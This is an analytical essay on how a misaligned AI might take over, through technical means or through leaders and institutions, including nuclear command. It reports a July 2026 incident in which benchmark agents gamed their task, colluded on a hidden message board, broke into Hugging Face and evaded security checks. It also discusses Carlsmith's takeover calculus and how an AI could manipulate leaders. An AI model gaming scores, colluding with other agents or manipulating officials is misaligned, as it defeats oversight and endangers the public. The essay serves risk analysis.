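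Authority here mainly gives the AI time, because soldiers who might have bombed the factories guard them instead. How badly it needs that time depends on how fast it could build an independent physical base by itself. Governments hardly matter if that takes a few weeks, as in *AGI Ruin*, but if it takes several years, the AI needs somebody's protection, most obviously a state's.

### Laboratories, factories and followers

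Sceptics think an AI would need years to build new weapons. The American F-35 fighter took about fifteen years from initial design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten to build and fit out. New weapons need special materials, precise machinery, repeated tests and workers who have learned by doing, so an AI with a brilliant design could still have to wait for the machine tools.

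The same doubt applies to research. The number of scientific articles published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, but progress hasn't obviously sped up to match. If experiments, instruments and data hold science back more than a shortage of clever people does, millions of artificial scientists may speed it up less than the scenarios assume. An AI can master the board game Go in a day by playing against itself, because the rules are complete and every game has a clear result, but it can't use self-play to learn how an untested organism behaves.

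Defenders of the scenarios reply that intelligence can partly replace experiments, since a researcher who forms better hypotheses needs fewer tests. They also argue that people who know what they are doing work far faster than people doing it for the first time, so the history of first attempts may be a poor guide to how fast an AI could work. And the AI, they say, needs only one futuristic technology to work, provided it gives a large enough advantage.

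These replies are strongest where a computer can check the result, as in programming and mathematics, and weakest where something has to be built or grown. They make a fast technical takeover harder to rule out, but they don't explain how an AI would get the factory it needs. Someone who accepts the long construction times can still defend a scenario like the one in *AI 2027*, where governments build the factories. The sceptics' point about materials is therefore a stronger objection to Yudkowsky's scenario than to takeover in general.

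Another objection to both kinds of route is that an AI communicating through text on a screen may not inspire the loyalty that conquerors such as Napoleon and Genghis Khan did. They succeeded largely because great numbers of people followed them, and their personal presence and record of victories did much to attract those followers. An AI that used a human front man would depend on him, and one that relied on bribes could have its accounts frozen. If an AI controlled its own territory, other countries could blockade it.

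The usual answer is that many people have ruled through others who held the official titles. An AI that has read most of the internet and talked with millions of users has also had a lot of practice with people. But advisers who rule this way sometimes lose power when the ruler stops listening to them, so the precedents support both sides. They do suggest that an AI wouldn't need its own mass following if it could influence someone whom others already obeyed.

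### The July 2026 incident

Until recently, the early steps of these scenarios were supported almost entirely by argument. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face is the best evidence so far of what a large group of AIs might do when it escapes its restrictions. METR's investigation of the attack, published on 26 August 2026, mainly covers 7 to 13 July.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. Agents stuck with an impossible task looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents joined the resulting message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About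 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

The agents were trying to get a better score. They had quickly worked out how to produce the required data for any task, but they believed that an automated scorer would check the records of their work and disqualify them for cheating. Most seem to have attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in how it worked. According to METR, the scorer didn't check their records, so they could have passed by just handing in the answer.

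The incident bears on the first two of the four steps common to both kinds of route. The agents acted against human intent, and many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that the "task [is] impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." They also gained new means, including working login details, control of some of Hugging Face's servers and access to private databases. They did much of this by organising themselves. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others risked ruining their own scores so that the group would learn something. Writers on takeover have long assumed that copies of an AI would cooperate in this way, and here separate agents did so without permission.

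There is also a little evidence on whether such behaviour can be corrected. OpenAI noticed a problem in early July, after heavy traffic from agents caused an outage. On 6 July it switched to a fresh copy of the software store, which erased the messages on an earlier board. Experiments restarted the next day, and by the evening of 8 July new agents were communicating again. The agent that set up the main board did not know of any other. Erasing the old agents' messages achieved little while the new agents had the same tendencies and a similar opportunity to communicate.

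METR found little evidence of the later steps. It describes no attempt by the agents to gain lasting power, build weapons or control anything physical. They tried to evade automated security checks, but METR found only rare and weak signs of reasoning about how to hide from people. Around 01:30 on 12 July a large share of them stopped at the same time, including all the main coordinators of the attack, probably because some outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. Some of those mistook the loss of access for a technical fault and decided to wait. The agents behaved very differently from Agent-5, which plans years ahead and takes care to seem trustworthy.

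METR's team had to leave much of the investigation's reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part, and had no time to check the classification of motives in detail. OpenAI has also reported that agents broke into more of its systems after 13 July. METR did not examine that period, though doing so might show more about how hard such agents are to stop. The investigation also did not cover whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

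The incident also doesn't show that AIs prefer technical routes. OpenAI had given these agents hacking tasks and had deliberately switched off safeguards against cyberattacks for the test. The agents could try to break into computers, but they had no role advising government officials. An AI that briefed a cabinet would have different opportunities, and a hacking test can't show how it would use them.

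METR describes one occasion when the agents did consider working through a person. An agent that had found email credentials considered emailing the owner of a restricted dataset to ask for access, and asked on the message board for consent. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, meaning manipulating people to get round security, and the first agent seems to have dropped it. One case is too little to establish a pattern, particularly when ethical objections so rarely stopped the agents from doing anything else. But most of *AI 2027* depends on the step they refused, winning the cooperation of someone who can grant access.

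## Why writers choose technical mechanisms

Writers who end a scenario with a pathogen or a swarm of tiny machines don't always believe that an AI would take over that way. Some chose the mechanism to make a point about capability, others to answer a particular kind of sceptic, and they usually explain why. Writers may not notice other influences on their choice, such as their training, and there is much less evidence for these.

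### The lower-bound argument

A Lawfare review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists three questions the book leaves open, including whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity. A writer can try to settle this by describing one attack that would work. In this lower-bound argument, the attack shows the least a very capable AI could do. It doesn't predict what the AI would do, so the argument still holds if the AI would prefer another method.

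*AGI Ruin* claims that a sufficiently capable AI with a reasonable channel to the outside world could easily gain overwhelming power "independent of human infrastructure". Nanotechnology is only Yudkowsky's usual example. He picked it because there is already fairly detailed analysis of what such machines could physically do, and he thinks even machines that met only the modest estimates could kill everyone. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the later book's story about Sable also comes with caveats that it is just an example.

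The logic is sound, since one workable attack is enough to show that an attack is possible, but the example does have to be workable. *Contra EY* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky's essay, asks whether an AI could destroy humanity without trial and error. If it couldn't, the nanotechnology example fails and its defenders need another. They can usually think of one, which may be why critics find the argument so hard to refute. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists several critiques of the book, including one called "Unfalsifiable stories of doom".

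The argument is also easy to misread. It sets a minimum on what a given AI could do, not on how capable an AI must be to be dangerous. Yudkowsky thinks an AI could be dangerous before it can design nanomachines, though a reader who has only heard about nanotechnology may conclude otherwise. His examples of dangerous systems in *AGI Ruin* include one that can "treat humans as manipulable machinery" and has any two-way contact with them, which requires no laboratory. But he mentions that example in one clause of a list, while he tells a vivid story about nanotechnology.

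The lower-bound argument is a good reason to tell a technical story, but it doesn't give writers much reason to leave out other kinds. A story about an attack that a weaker AI could carry out would be a more urgent warning, because such an AI would exist sooner.

AI safety writers may also use nanotechnology as an example partly for historical reasons. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo?* quotes an early forecast of a nanotechnology war before 2015 and a self-improving AI surpassing humanity around 2020. People with those expectations thought nanomachines would soon exist anyway, so a scenario in which an AI used them needed little explanation. This would explain the popularity of nanotechnology as an example, but not the pathogens and hacking in newer scenarios.

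### Answering "nobody would hand it power"

People often object to takeover stories by saying that nobody would put an AI in charge of anything important, and that people could unplug it if it misbehaved. This objection applies to the first step of a story in which a president gives an AI command of the army. A story in which the AI escapes and builds its own weapons avoids the objection, because the AI never needs anyone's permission.

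Some writers have such objections in mind. *Resources for Chapter 6*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists questions the chapter answers, including how an AI can threaten people when it's "stuck inside a computer". In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky replies to readers who think AIs can't be dangerous without bodies. He leaves aside why AIs would attack and asks only whether they would win.

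Karnofsky expects people to hand over a lot of control to AI. He thinks the profits from AI will lead companies to use it in high-level decisions, and perhaps to let it control robots and weapons. But he also considers a world that moves slowly and creates few AIs, so that his conclusion doesn't depend on people being reckless. That is a good reason to describe how AI could take control without people's consent, since a danger is worse if careful people can't avoid it.

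The fewer people the AI needs, the more the story sounds like science fiction. (The Chapter 6 list also includes a question about "impossible sci-fi technology".) Cold Takes avoids this problem in an unusual way, by dropping the assumption of superintelligence. Karnofsky supposes instead that an AI can do roughly what a remote worker can. He estimates that whoever trained it could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year, more than a hundred times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves.

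These copies would still be vulnerable at first, because people could attack or switch off the few places that housed most of the servers. The copies would need a base safe from shutdown. Karnofsky suggests that they could threaten political leaders and chief executives, make a deal with a government, or recruit human allies to rent property for them. When he gives the AI only human-level abilities, people with authority become relevant again, even though his definition of "defeat" leaves out subtle manipulation.

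### Is politics too slow?

Bostrom passes over the political route mainly because it is slow. That makes sense if an AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days, since no election or appointment would take place in that time. If the same progress takes years, the AI has time to become a trusted adviser, and for much of that period it may be too weak to take control on its own. Writers who expect slower progress therefore tend to describe AIs that people deliberately deploy and give power to. These writers have to explain why people keep using the AIs after things start to go wrong, and they usually point to competition.

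Politics isn't always slow, either. Winning a leader's trust may take years, but a leader's order can reach an army in minutes. An AI that was already a trusted adviser when it became dangerous would not need those years.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, writes in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Windows on Theory, 2026) that he finds *AI 2027* much more realistic than the story of Sable, because it depends less on a sudden jump in capability and more on a series of AIs inside plausible laboratories and national-security institutions. He thinks such a takeover has become less likely, but can't rule it out. Turchin and Denkenberger argue in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* that different kinds of catastrophe dominate at different levels of AI ability. If they are right, the view that politics is too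 slow is a good reason to ignore institutions when writing about the most capable AIs, but it becomes a bias when applied to weaker ones.

### What changes if winning is hard

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, argues in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) that Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's classic arguments depend heavily on the assumption that an AI could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. He asks what the AI would decide if takeover were harder.

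He counts an AI as seeking takeover only if it chooses a plan partly because it expects the plan to lead there. It must therefore be able to make plans, stick to them and think of takeover as an option. It must also care about some outcome in the world, over a long enough period for takeover to help. Given all that, whether it tries depends on five things:

- **Ambition:** how much it values the world it would have after succeeding.
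- **Inhibition:** how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing.
- **Chance of success:** how likely it thinks its best takeover plan is to work.
- **Aversion to failure:** how bad it would find a failed attempt.
- **Satisfaction without takeover:** how much it values its best peaceful alternative.

Carlsmith assumes that the AI weighs these roughly as an expected value. In a simplified form, it attempts a takeover if

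*p*(*S* − *I*) + (1 − *p*)*F* > *B*

where *p* is the chance of success, *S* the value of success, *I* the cost of overriding its inhibitions, *F* the value of a failed attempt and *B* the value of the best peaceful alternative.

Suppose success is worth 100 to the AI, failure 0 and peaceful work 80. An AI without inhibitions tries if its chance of success is above 80%. If the only available plan involves deception, and the AI dislikes deception enough to subtract 10 from the value of success, it tries only if the chance is above 89%.

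In the classic arguments, *p* is nearly 1, so failure hardly matters. The AI also has so many possible plans that it can find one that doesn't trigger its inhibitions, which makes *I* nearly zero. The outcome then depends only on whether *S* is greater than *B*, so even a tiny preference for ruling the world is enough. Carlsmith cites Bostrom's example of an AI that has to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world to check that it has. Even a 1% chance that the attempt would get the AI shut down and its paperclip destroyed would make the plan much less attractive.

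This helps to explain why writers have felt free to choose any mechanism they like. If nearly every route works, the one a writer describes is only an example, and the simplest to describe is the one that involves the fewest people. But if it is hard for the AI to win, the writer needs to know which route it would take, how likely that route is to work, what would follow if it failed, and what the AI would have to be willing to do.

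The answers could favour an institutional route, though this is conjecture and Carlsmith doesn't make the comparison. A developer would probably shut down an AI that tried and failed to hack it, whereas bad advice to a minister might pass for an honest mistake. Developers can also train an AI to avoid hacking, but they can hardly do the same for advice when giving it is the AI's job. But a slow institutional plan gives people years to notice it or to replace the AI with a newer model.

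Readers of Carlsmith's essay disagreed about *B*, the value a misaligned AI would place on peaceful alternatives. One commenter thought it would be almost zero. If *B* is 5 in the example above, an AI without inhibitions would attempt a takeover whenever its chance of success was over 5%, so even weak AIs would try. Matthew Barnett argued that peaceful alternatives could be worth a lot, because an AI that wanted paperclips could lawfully sell its services and buy a huge number of them, while a violent takeover would be wasteful and might fail.

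Daniel Kokotajlo replied that people should also fear takeovers that break no law. His extreme examples included AIs that spread an ideology so persuasive that people worship them. Barnett conceded that his argument didn't cover a peaceful handover of control. He preferred to discuss violent or unlawful takeovers because it is hard to tell honest persuasion from propaganda when speculating about the future.

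Barnett's preference is another reason for choosing technical mechanisms. Everyone agrees that releasing a pathogen is an attack, but an AI that gains power by giving good advice may never do anything obviously wrong. Clear examples are useful in an argument, but researchers who use clarity to decide which dangers to study will leave out those that people would find hardest to recognise.

### Influences that writers may not notice

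Many people who work on AI trained in computer science, so hacking may come to mind more easily than how a government cabinet works. This explanation is plausible, but there seems to be no direct evidence for it, such as a comparison of scenarios by writers with different training. Some writers also don't fit it. Bostrom and Carlsmith emphasise technical mechanisms, although both are philosophers. Barak is a computer scientist, and he treats concentration of power among a few people as a family of risks alongside misuse and misalignment.

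There is better evidence that attention depends partly on what researchers can test. In a hacking test, the AI either breaks into the program or doesn't, and a company can repeat the test thousands of times, but nobody can rerun a government with a different AI adviser. An experiment could measure whether an AI changes a stranger's mind in one conversation, but that is very different from winning a minister's trust over two years.

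Company policies fit this pattern. According to Windows on Theory, the safety policies of many leading AI companies cover catastrophic cyberattacks and biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear harm. Barak wants restrictions on AI to address "specific measurable risks" instead of hypothetical ones. That is sensible for rules, since a company can't enforce a limit it can't measure. But it's a bias to treat a risk as smaller because there is no test for it. The availability of tests also can't explain why writers chose the older scenarios, because Bostrom described his takeover scenario in 2014, when there was no AI to test for such abilities.

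Definitions have a similar effect. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, lists the risk of AI takeover separately from the risk of "human takeover" by whoever controls superintelligence. The distinction makes sense because the two risks may need opposite remedies. As Barak points out, fear of misuse or of a rogue AI is a reason to restrict access to powerful models, while fear of concentrated power is a reason to widen it. But a writer who leaves out human takeover may also leave out the president's office, though an AI could gain power through that office too. Carlsmith's requirement that the AI plan its takeover excludes gradual disempowerment, which could happen without any AI intending it.

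Writers may also choose technical mechanisms out of tact. A convincing story about the capture of a government has to explain which officials would give way and why, and readers may take it as an accusation against the current officeholders. Yudkowsky comes closest to admitting this motive in *AGI Ruin*. He thinks that whoever first builds a safe and powerful AI would have to use it for some drastic act that stops everyone else from building a dangerous one. His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He doesn't recommend this, but he uses it as an example because he can easily disown it if someone objects, while every real option he knows of is too far outside acceptable political debate.

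Here a prominent writer openly replaces a politically awkward idea with a technical one. But the example involves an act that people would carry out with an obedient AI, so it is only indirect evidence about takeover scenarios. Writers can also be tactful without leaving out institutions. *AI 2027* refers to its president only by title and still gives the office a large part in the plot.

Writers may also choose technical mechanisms because they make better stories. The Spectator's review, *The end is nigh*, connects the parables in Yudkowsky and Soares's book with Yudkowsky's earlier fan fiction. A single villain with a secret plan makes a better story than a dozen ministries that slowly stop checking their figures. Barak guesses that if AI turns out badly, the result will be a "hot mess" with many causes and no single decisive event, which would be very hard to turn into a plot. It is again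 conjecture that this has influenced what anyone writes, but there is good experimental evidence that a well-told story affects how likely people think an event is.

### Why detail makes a scenario feel likely

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda to 142 undergraduates. She was 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She had studied philosophy, and as a student had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. The students had to choose whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement.

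Of the students, 85% chose the second answer, which can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. This mistake is the conjunction fallacy. A conjunction is a claim that several things are all true, and it can never be more probable than any one of them:

*P*(*A* and *B*) ≤ *P*(*A*)

The extra detail made the description fit Linda better, and the students judged probability by fit. Statistical training made this error less common but did not eliminate it. When students rated the two statements on a scale from 1 to 9, 82% of undergraduates rated the conjunction higher, compared with 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses.

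Predictions can go wrong in the same way. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 participants at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts, to estimate probabilities for the following year. One group gave an average probability of 0.14% to a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Another group gave an average of 0.47% to a Soviet invasion of Poland *and* the same suspension. Students gave 2.2% to a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, but 3.1% to a flood of that size following an earthquake in California.

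Psychologists still disagree about what such results mean. In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, Collins reviews the best-known dispute, in which Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many such errors disappear when people think about frequencies, such as how many women in a thousand, rather than the probability of a single case. One can also defend the forecasters. Those who read about Poland had learned of a way relations might break down. The others may not have thought of it, and so may have estimated too low. This defence doesn't work for the Linda problem, where the same people saw both answers.

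Tversky and Kahneman say that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible, but can be very misleading as a guide to its probability. The lower-bound argument is consistent with this, since it uses a scenario to show that an outcome is feasible, but readers go wrong when they treat the same scenario as a forecast.

Long before he wrote *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky applied the conjunction fallacy to predictions of catastrophe and warned that vivid scenarios can draw money towards needlessly narrow defences (*Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, 2006). He cited a study of business students who were about to travel to Bangkok. On average, they were willing to pay $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home and $13.90 for insurance on both flights, but only $7.44 for insurance on the whole trip.

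Detail can make political stories more convincing as well as technical ones, so the fallacy doesn't in itself favour technical stories. But Tversky and Kahneman also note that when people judge probability by imagining scenarios, they favour outcomes that follow from a series of likely steps, such as a plan that succeeds, over equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways. A takeover by one AI with a plan is an outcome of the first kind. A government could lose control through many different small failures, and no single account of how it happened would sound very likely.

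### The arithmetic of steps and routes

Suppose a takeover requires five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have. Each step is likely, but the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A sixth step at 80% would reduce it to 26%.

An AI may have more than one route, though. If it has four routes of this kind and they are independent, so that failure on one doesn't change the odds of success on the others, the chance that all four fail is 0.67⁴, or about 20%, and the chance that at least one works is about 80%. If the routes are fully correlated, they succeed or fail together, and four are no better than one. Most real cases would fall in between. For example, every route might begin with the same AI hiding its aims from the same people.

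| Routes available, each with five steps at 80% | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|
| One route | 33% |
| Four fully correlated routes | 33% |
| Four routes that share their first step and are otherwise independent | 70% |
| Four independent routes | 80% |

A critic who multiplies the steps of one scenario and gets a small number has therefore not shown that takeover is unlikely. Listing many scenarios doesn't show that it is likely either, because they may all depend on the same doubtful assumption. Multiplying can also make safety look unlikely. If safety depends on five precautions that must all hold, and each independently has an 80% chance of holding, the chance of staying safe is 33%. Yudkowsky warns about this too, since a detailed account of why everything will be fine also depends on many claims all being true.

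The same rules apply to institutional stories. Suppose a head of government starts to rely on an AI adviser, the staff stop checking its work, its advice begins to serve a hidden aim, ministries carry out the resulting orders, and nobody reverses them in time. If each of these five steps has an 80% chance, the chance of all five happening is also 33%. At the same rate, the takeover in *AI 2027* would have a 21% chance if it needed all seven of the decisions in the story, which it may not.

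The number of institutions matters in the same way as the number of technical routes. If four ministries use different AIs and check them separately, the chance that at least one loses control in this way could approach 80%. If all four use the same AI and rely on the same office to check it, the chance stays closer to 33%, but if one ministry loses control, the other three probably will too.

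## Influence over leaders who can order the use of force

An AI may have to win over only one person to take control of a dictatorship. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) that dictators are therefore probably the weakest spot in humanity's defences against AI. In a passage of the book reposted by Newwz Space, he writes that the easiest way for an AI to seize power would be to ingratiate itself with "some paranoid Tiberius", rather than to break out of a laboratory.

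### Harari's argument and its critics

In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with the magazine Noema, Harari says he thinks an AI adviser could very easily manipulate today's dictators. He notes that no Roman emperor fell to a democratic revolution, but generals, provincial governors and relatives killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. Where one person holds all the power, whoever controls that person controls the state. Harari adds that autocrats tend to be paranoid, which courtiers have always known how to exploit, and that an AI adviser would be far more capable than the ruler it served.

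He describes a dictatorship as a network in which all information flows to one centre. In a democracy, many centres make their own decisions, and courts, elections and a free press can correct leaders' mistakes. He says in Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators* that an AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media and large companies. Dictators still have a strong reason to use AI, because it might be able to process all the information that reaches the centre, which Soviet officials in Moscow could never do.

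Reason's *The Fantastical Scenarios of Yuval Noah Harari*, a hostile review of *Nexus*, argues that people's beliefs are less malleable than Harari supposes. It also accuses him of assuming that trends continue and that nobody ever develops countermeasures. Harari links the fall of the Roman Republic to inadequate information networks, but the review counters that Julius Caesar rose partly because his reports from Gaul reached Rome so quickly. In *The Doom Nexus* (2025), the historian Niall Ferguson calls Harari a prophet of doom and blames the alarmism about AI in *Nexus* on "shallow scholarship".

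Subordinates overthrew many Roman emperors, so Harari could be right about dictators even if he is wrong about the Republic. But the Roman record supports him less than it seems to, because the generals who overthrew emperors had legions, and an AI adviser, like a eunuch or a counsellor, would have none. Historians also hear mostly about the courtiers who succeeded, and nobody knows how many tried to manipulate a ruler and were executed.

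A paranoid ruler may believe an AI adviser that confirms their suspicions, or may refuse to rely on a machine that foreigners could have tampered with. Harari himself advises dictators not to rush to embrace AI, and those who took his advice would be harder for an AI to influence.

### Six steps, and two different goals

To rule through a leader, an AI would need access to the leader, the leader's trust, and control over what the leader sees. The leader would then have to give an order that subordinates obey, and the AI would need some way to keep its influence when the leader is replaced. How much of each it needs depends on whether the result is a single catastrophe or lasting power.

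| Step | For one catastrophic order | For lasting power |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A place anywhere along the line that informs the leader | Regular contact, or influence over the staff who have it |
| Trust | Enough for a single decision | Enough to survive its own mistakes and its rivals' accusations |
| Control over what the leader sees | Minutes or days | Years, including news about the AI itself |
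| An order | One | A steady supply, on many subjects |
| Obedience by subordinates | The few people who carry out that order | Ministries, police and armed forces |
| Survival when the leader changes | Not needed | A successor who keeps the AI |

A leader's staff can deny an AI direct access to the leader, but this does little to limit its influence if they use it to write the briefing papers. The AI would find it harder to keep the leader's trust than to win it. Ministers and the leader's relatives who lose influence to the AI have a strong motive to report its errors, and the government may replace it with a newer model.

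Control over what a leader sees can fail if the leader has even one independent source of information, such as a rival intelligence agency, a foreign broadcaster or a phone call to the other country's government. Democracies have more such sources, but many dictators also run several competing security services because they don't trust any one of them.

An AI that influences a leader can only obtain orders that the leader is willing to give. Subordinates can then refuse the order, delay it, leak it or remove the leader. Harari's history suggests that this limits the AI's power, because generals who could overthrow an emperor could also overthrow one controlled by an AI. A new leader would probably bring new advisers. Democracies change leaders on known dates, while a dictator may last for decades, but a coup would probably remove the dictator's trusted AI too.

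Harari's contrast between dictatorships and democracies therefore holds best for lasting power, because Congress and the courts can obstruct a president over months but can do very little in a few minutes. The president alone can order a nuclear strike, and for that decision the United States concentrates authority in one person as completely as any dictatorship.

### Nuclear launch in the United States

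Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. The president would normally consult the defence secretary and senior officers but doesn't need their consent. Officers should refuse an unlawful order, but they would probably think it lawful to retaliate against what looked like a real attack.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, stresses that the president's decision to give such an order comes at the end of a long chain. Sensors on the ground, in the air, at sea and in space detect signs of an attack. Military staff assess them and pass on warnings, the president and advisers consider the options, and commanders transmit any order to the forces. Leaders have days or weeks in some crises, but they may have only minutes if they are considering a launch before incoming missiles land.

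An AI could affect the early part of this chain without communicating directly with the president. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear communications or formal decision procedures, but he thought its use in neighbouring systems, such as intelligence analysis and conventional sensors, was almost certain. The boundary between the two is blurred. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems, and many others feed information into them. A president might not know that AI had shaped a warning, so Shanahan wants staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

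Official policy mostly concerns the final decision to use force and its execution. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed, without binding their countries, that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, as having said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

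An AI that supplied a false warning would not break such a promise, since a human would still decide. A 2022 working paper by the United States, Britain and France made a broader promise of human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. According to Shanahan, a draft of a later American declaration on military AI contained similar language, but the published version doesn't mention nuclear weapons. General Anthony Cotton, who then led US Strategic Command, told senators in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" but would keep AI subordinate to human authority.

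An AI's influence over leaders who can order the use of force could lead to a nuclear war that destroys the power stations and data centres the AI needs. An AI that wanted to rule would therefore have good reason to prevent such a war. The more plausible danger is an AI that makes a mistake, or one whose aims don't depend on its own survival.

### What persuasion trials can show

Experiments can test part of the claim that leaders would be easy to manipulate. The largest set is in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. The researchers told 19 AI models to change participants' minds on one of 707 political issues, in conversations that averaged nine minutes. The most persuasive model shifted opinion by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group.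 In a follow-up a month later, 36% to 42% of one model's effect remained.

The models were most persuasive when instructed to present facts and evidence, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to added less than one point, which is some evidence against the idea that an AI could sway a ruler by finding a personal weakness. But these models had only a short personal profile, while an AI adviser could learn from years of daily contact. A leader can also ask staff to check the facts.

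Changing an opinion is different from getting someone to act on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults in which AI models asked people to sign real petitions. In the second, a conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The effect on action was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, and the techniques that changed the most minds were not the ones that produced the most signatures.

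If that carries over to leaders, an AI could more easily get a hawkish president to attack than make a cautious one hawkish. Whether it carries over is very uncertain, because signing a petition involves almost no effort or risk, and the researchers paid the participants to have the conversation.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, come closest to the case of a secretly manipulative adviser. They built a chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, one group's chatbot began to argue quietly against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end, and a third group served as a control.

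Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary). The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote among participants on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden campaign would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation would have shifted it by 21 points.

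Lack of opportunity explains some of this. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and four in ten users never saw it do so. An AI advising a defence minister would have more opportunities, because the minister would regularly ask it about defence. But in the experiment, users whose habits gave the chatbot the most openings changed their minds no more than those who gave it the fewest, despite having more than twice as many persuasive conversations. Users in the hidden-persuasion group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were a little less willing to keep using it. For an adviser who depends on trust, the reduced willingness could matter more than the perceived bias.

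None of these trials included heads of government. Leaders are probably harder to persuade than volunteers, because they have firm views on the subjects they deal with and have spent their careers among people who want something from them. A leader would also hear from human advisers who could answer the AI's arguments. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) is a poor guide to how an AI would fare against such advisers, because its human advocates appeared only in videos of 30 to 60 seconds, while the chatbots could hold a conversation.

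However, the trials measure average effects, and Harari's argument depends on only one exceptional case. Even if the average effect is small, a few people could still come to rely on a chatbot for everything, and the trials can't rule out that one of them will some day lead a country.

### When the adviser is wrong

An AI that controls what a leader sees may not need to persuade anyone, since a false report can make a disastrous order look reasonable. It could instead exploit automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested for this bias in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had a few seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then received advice, sometimes wrong, from a supposed AI or human analyst, and could change their answer.

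In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials. The figure for 702 members of the public of similar age and education was 9.0%. When the researchers looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as practice scores, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2%. On this task, then, ordinary volunteers made future officers look about twice as gullible as they were. (The public had taken the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, so greater familiarity with AI may explain some of the gap.)

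The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been through extensive testing. Trusting a tested adviser more is sensible, but it also means that people would be least likely to resist the mistakes of an AI with an excellent record. In the easier rounds, the cadets could also check the advice by looking at the aircraft again, whereas a president who receives a missile warning can't look at the missiles.

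People under stress can also ignore a machine that is right. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues say the crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian. Such distrust would make it harder for an AI to manipulate a leader, but it would also make the leader more likely to dismiss a correct warning that an apparent attack was a false alarm.

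### Language models in simulated crises

Other researchers have studied what AI models choose when they play the leader. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, the two models playing assessed the situation and predicted each other's move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

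At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Models reached all-out nuclear war only three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice after choosing something less extreme, because random accidents in the game could escalate a move. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every game against the other two models, but with a deadline it used them in every game and won 75% of its games. A safety test without a deadline would have made it look like a very cautious adviser.

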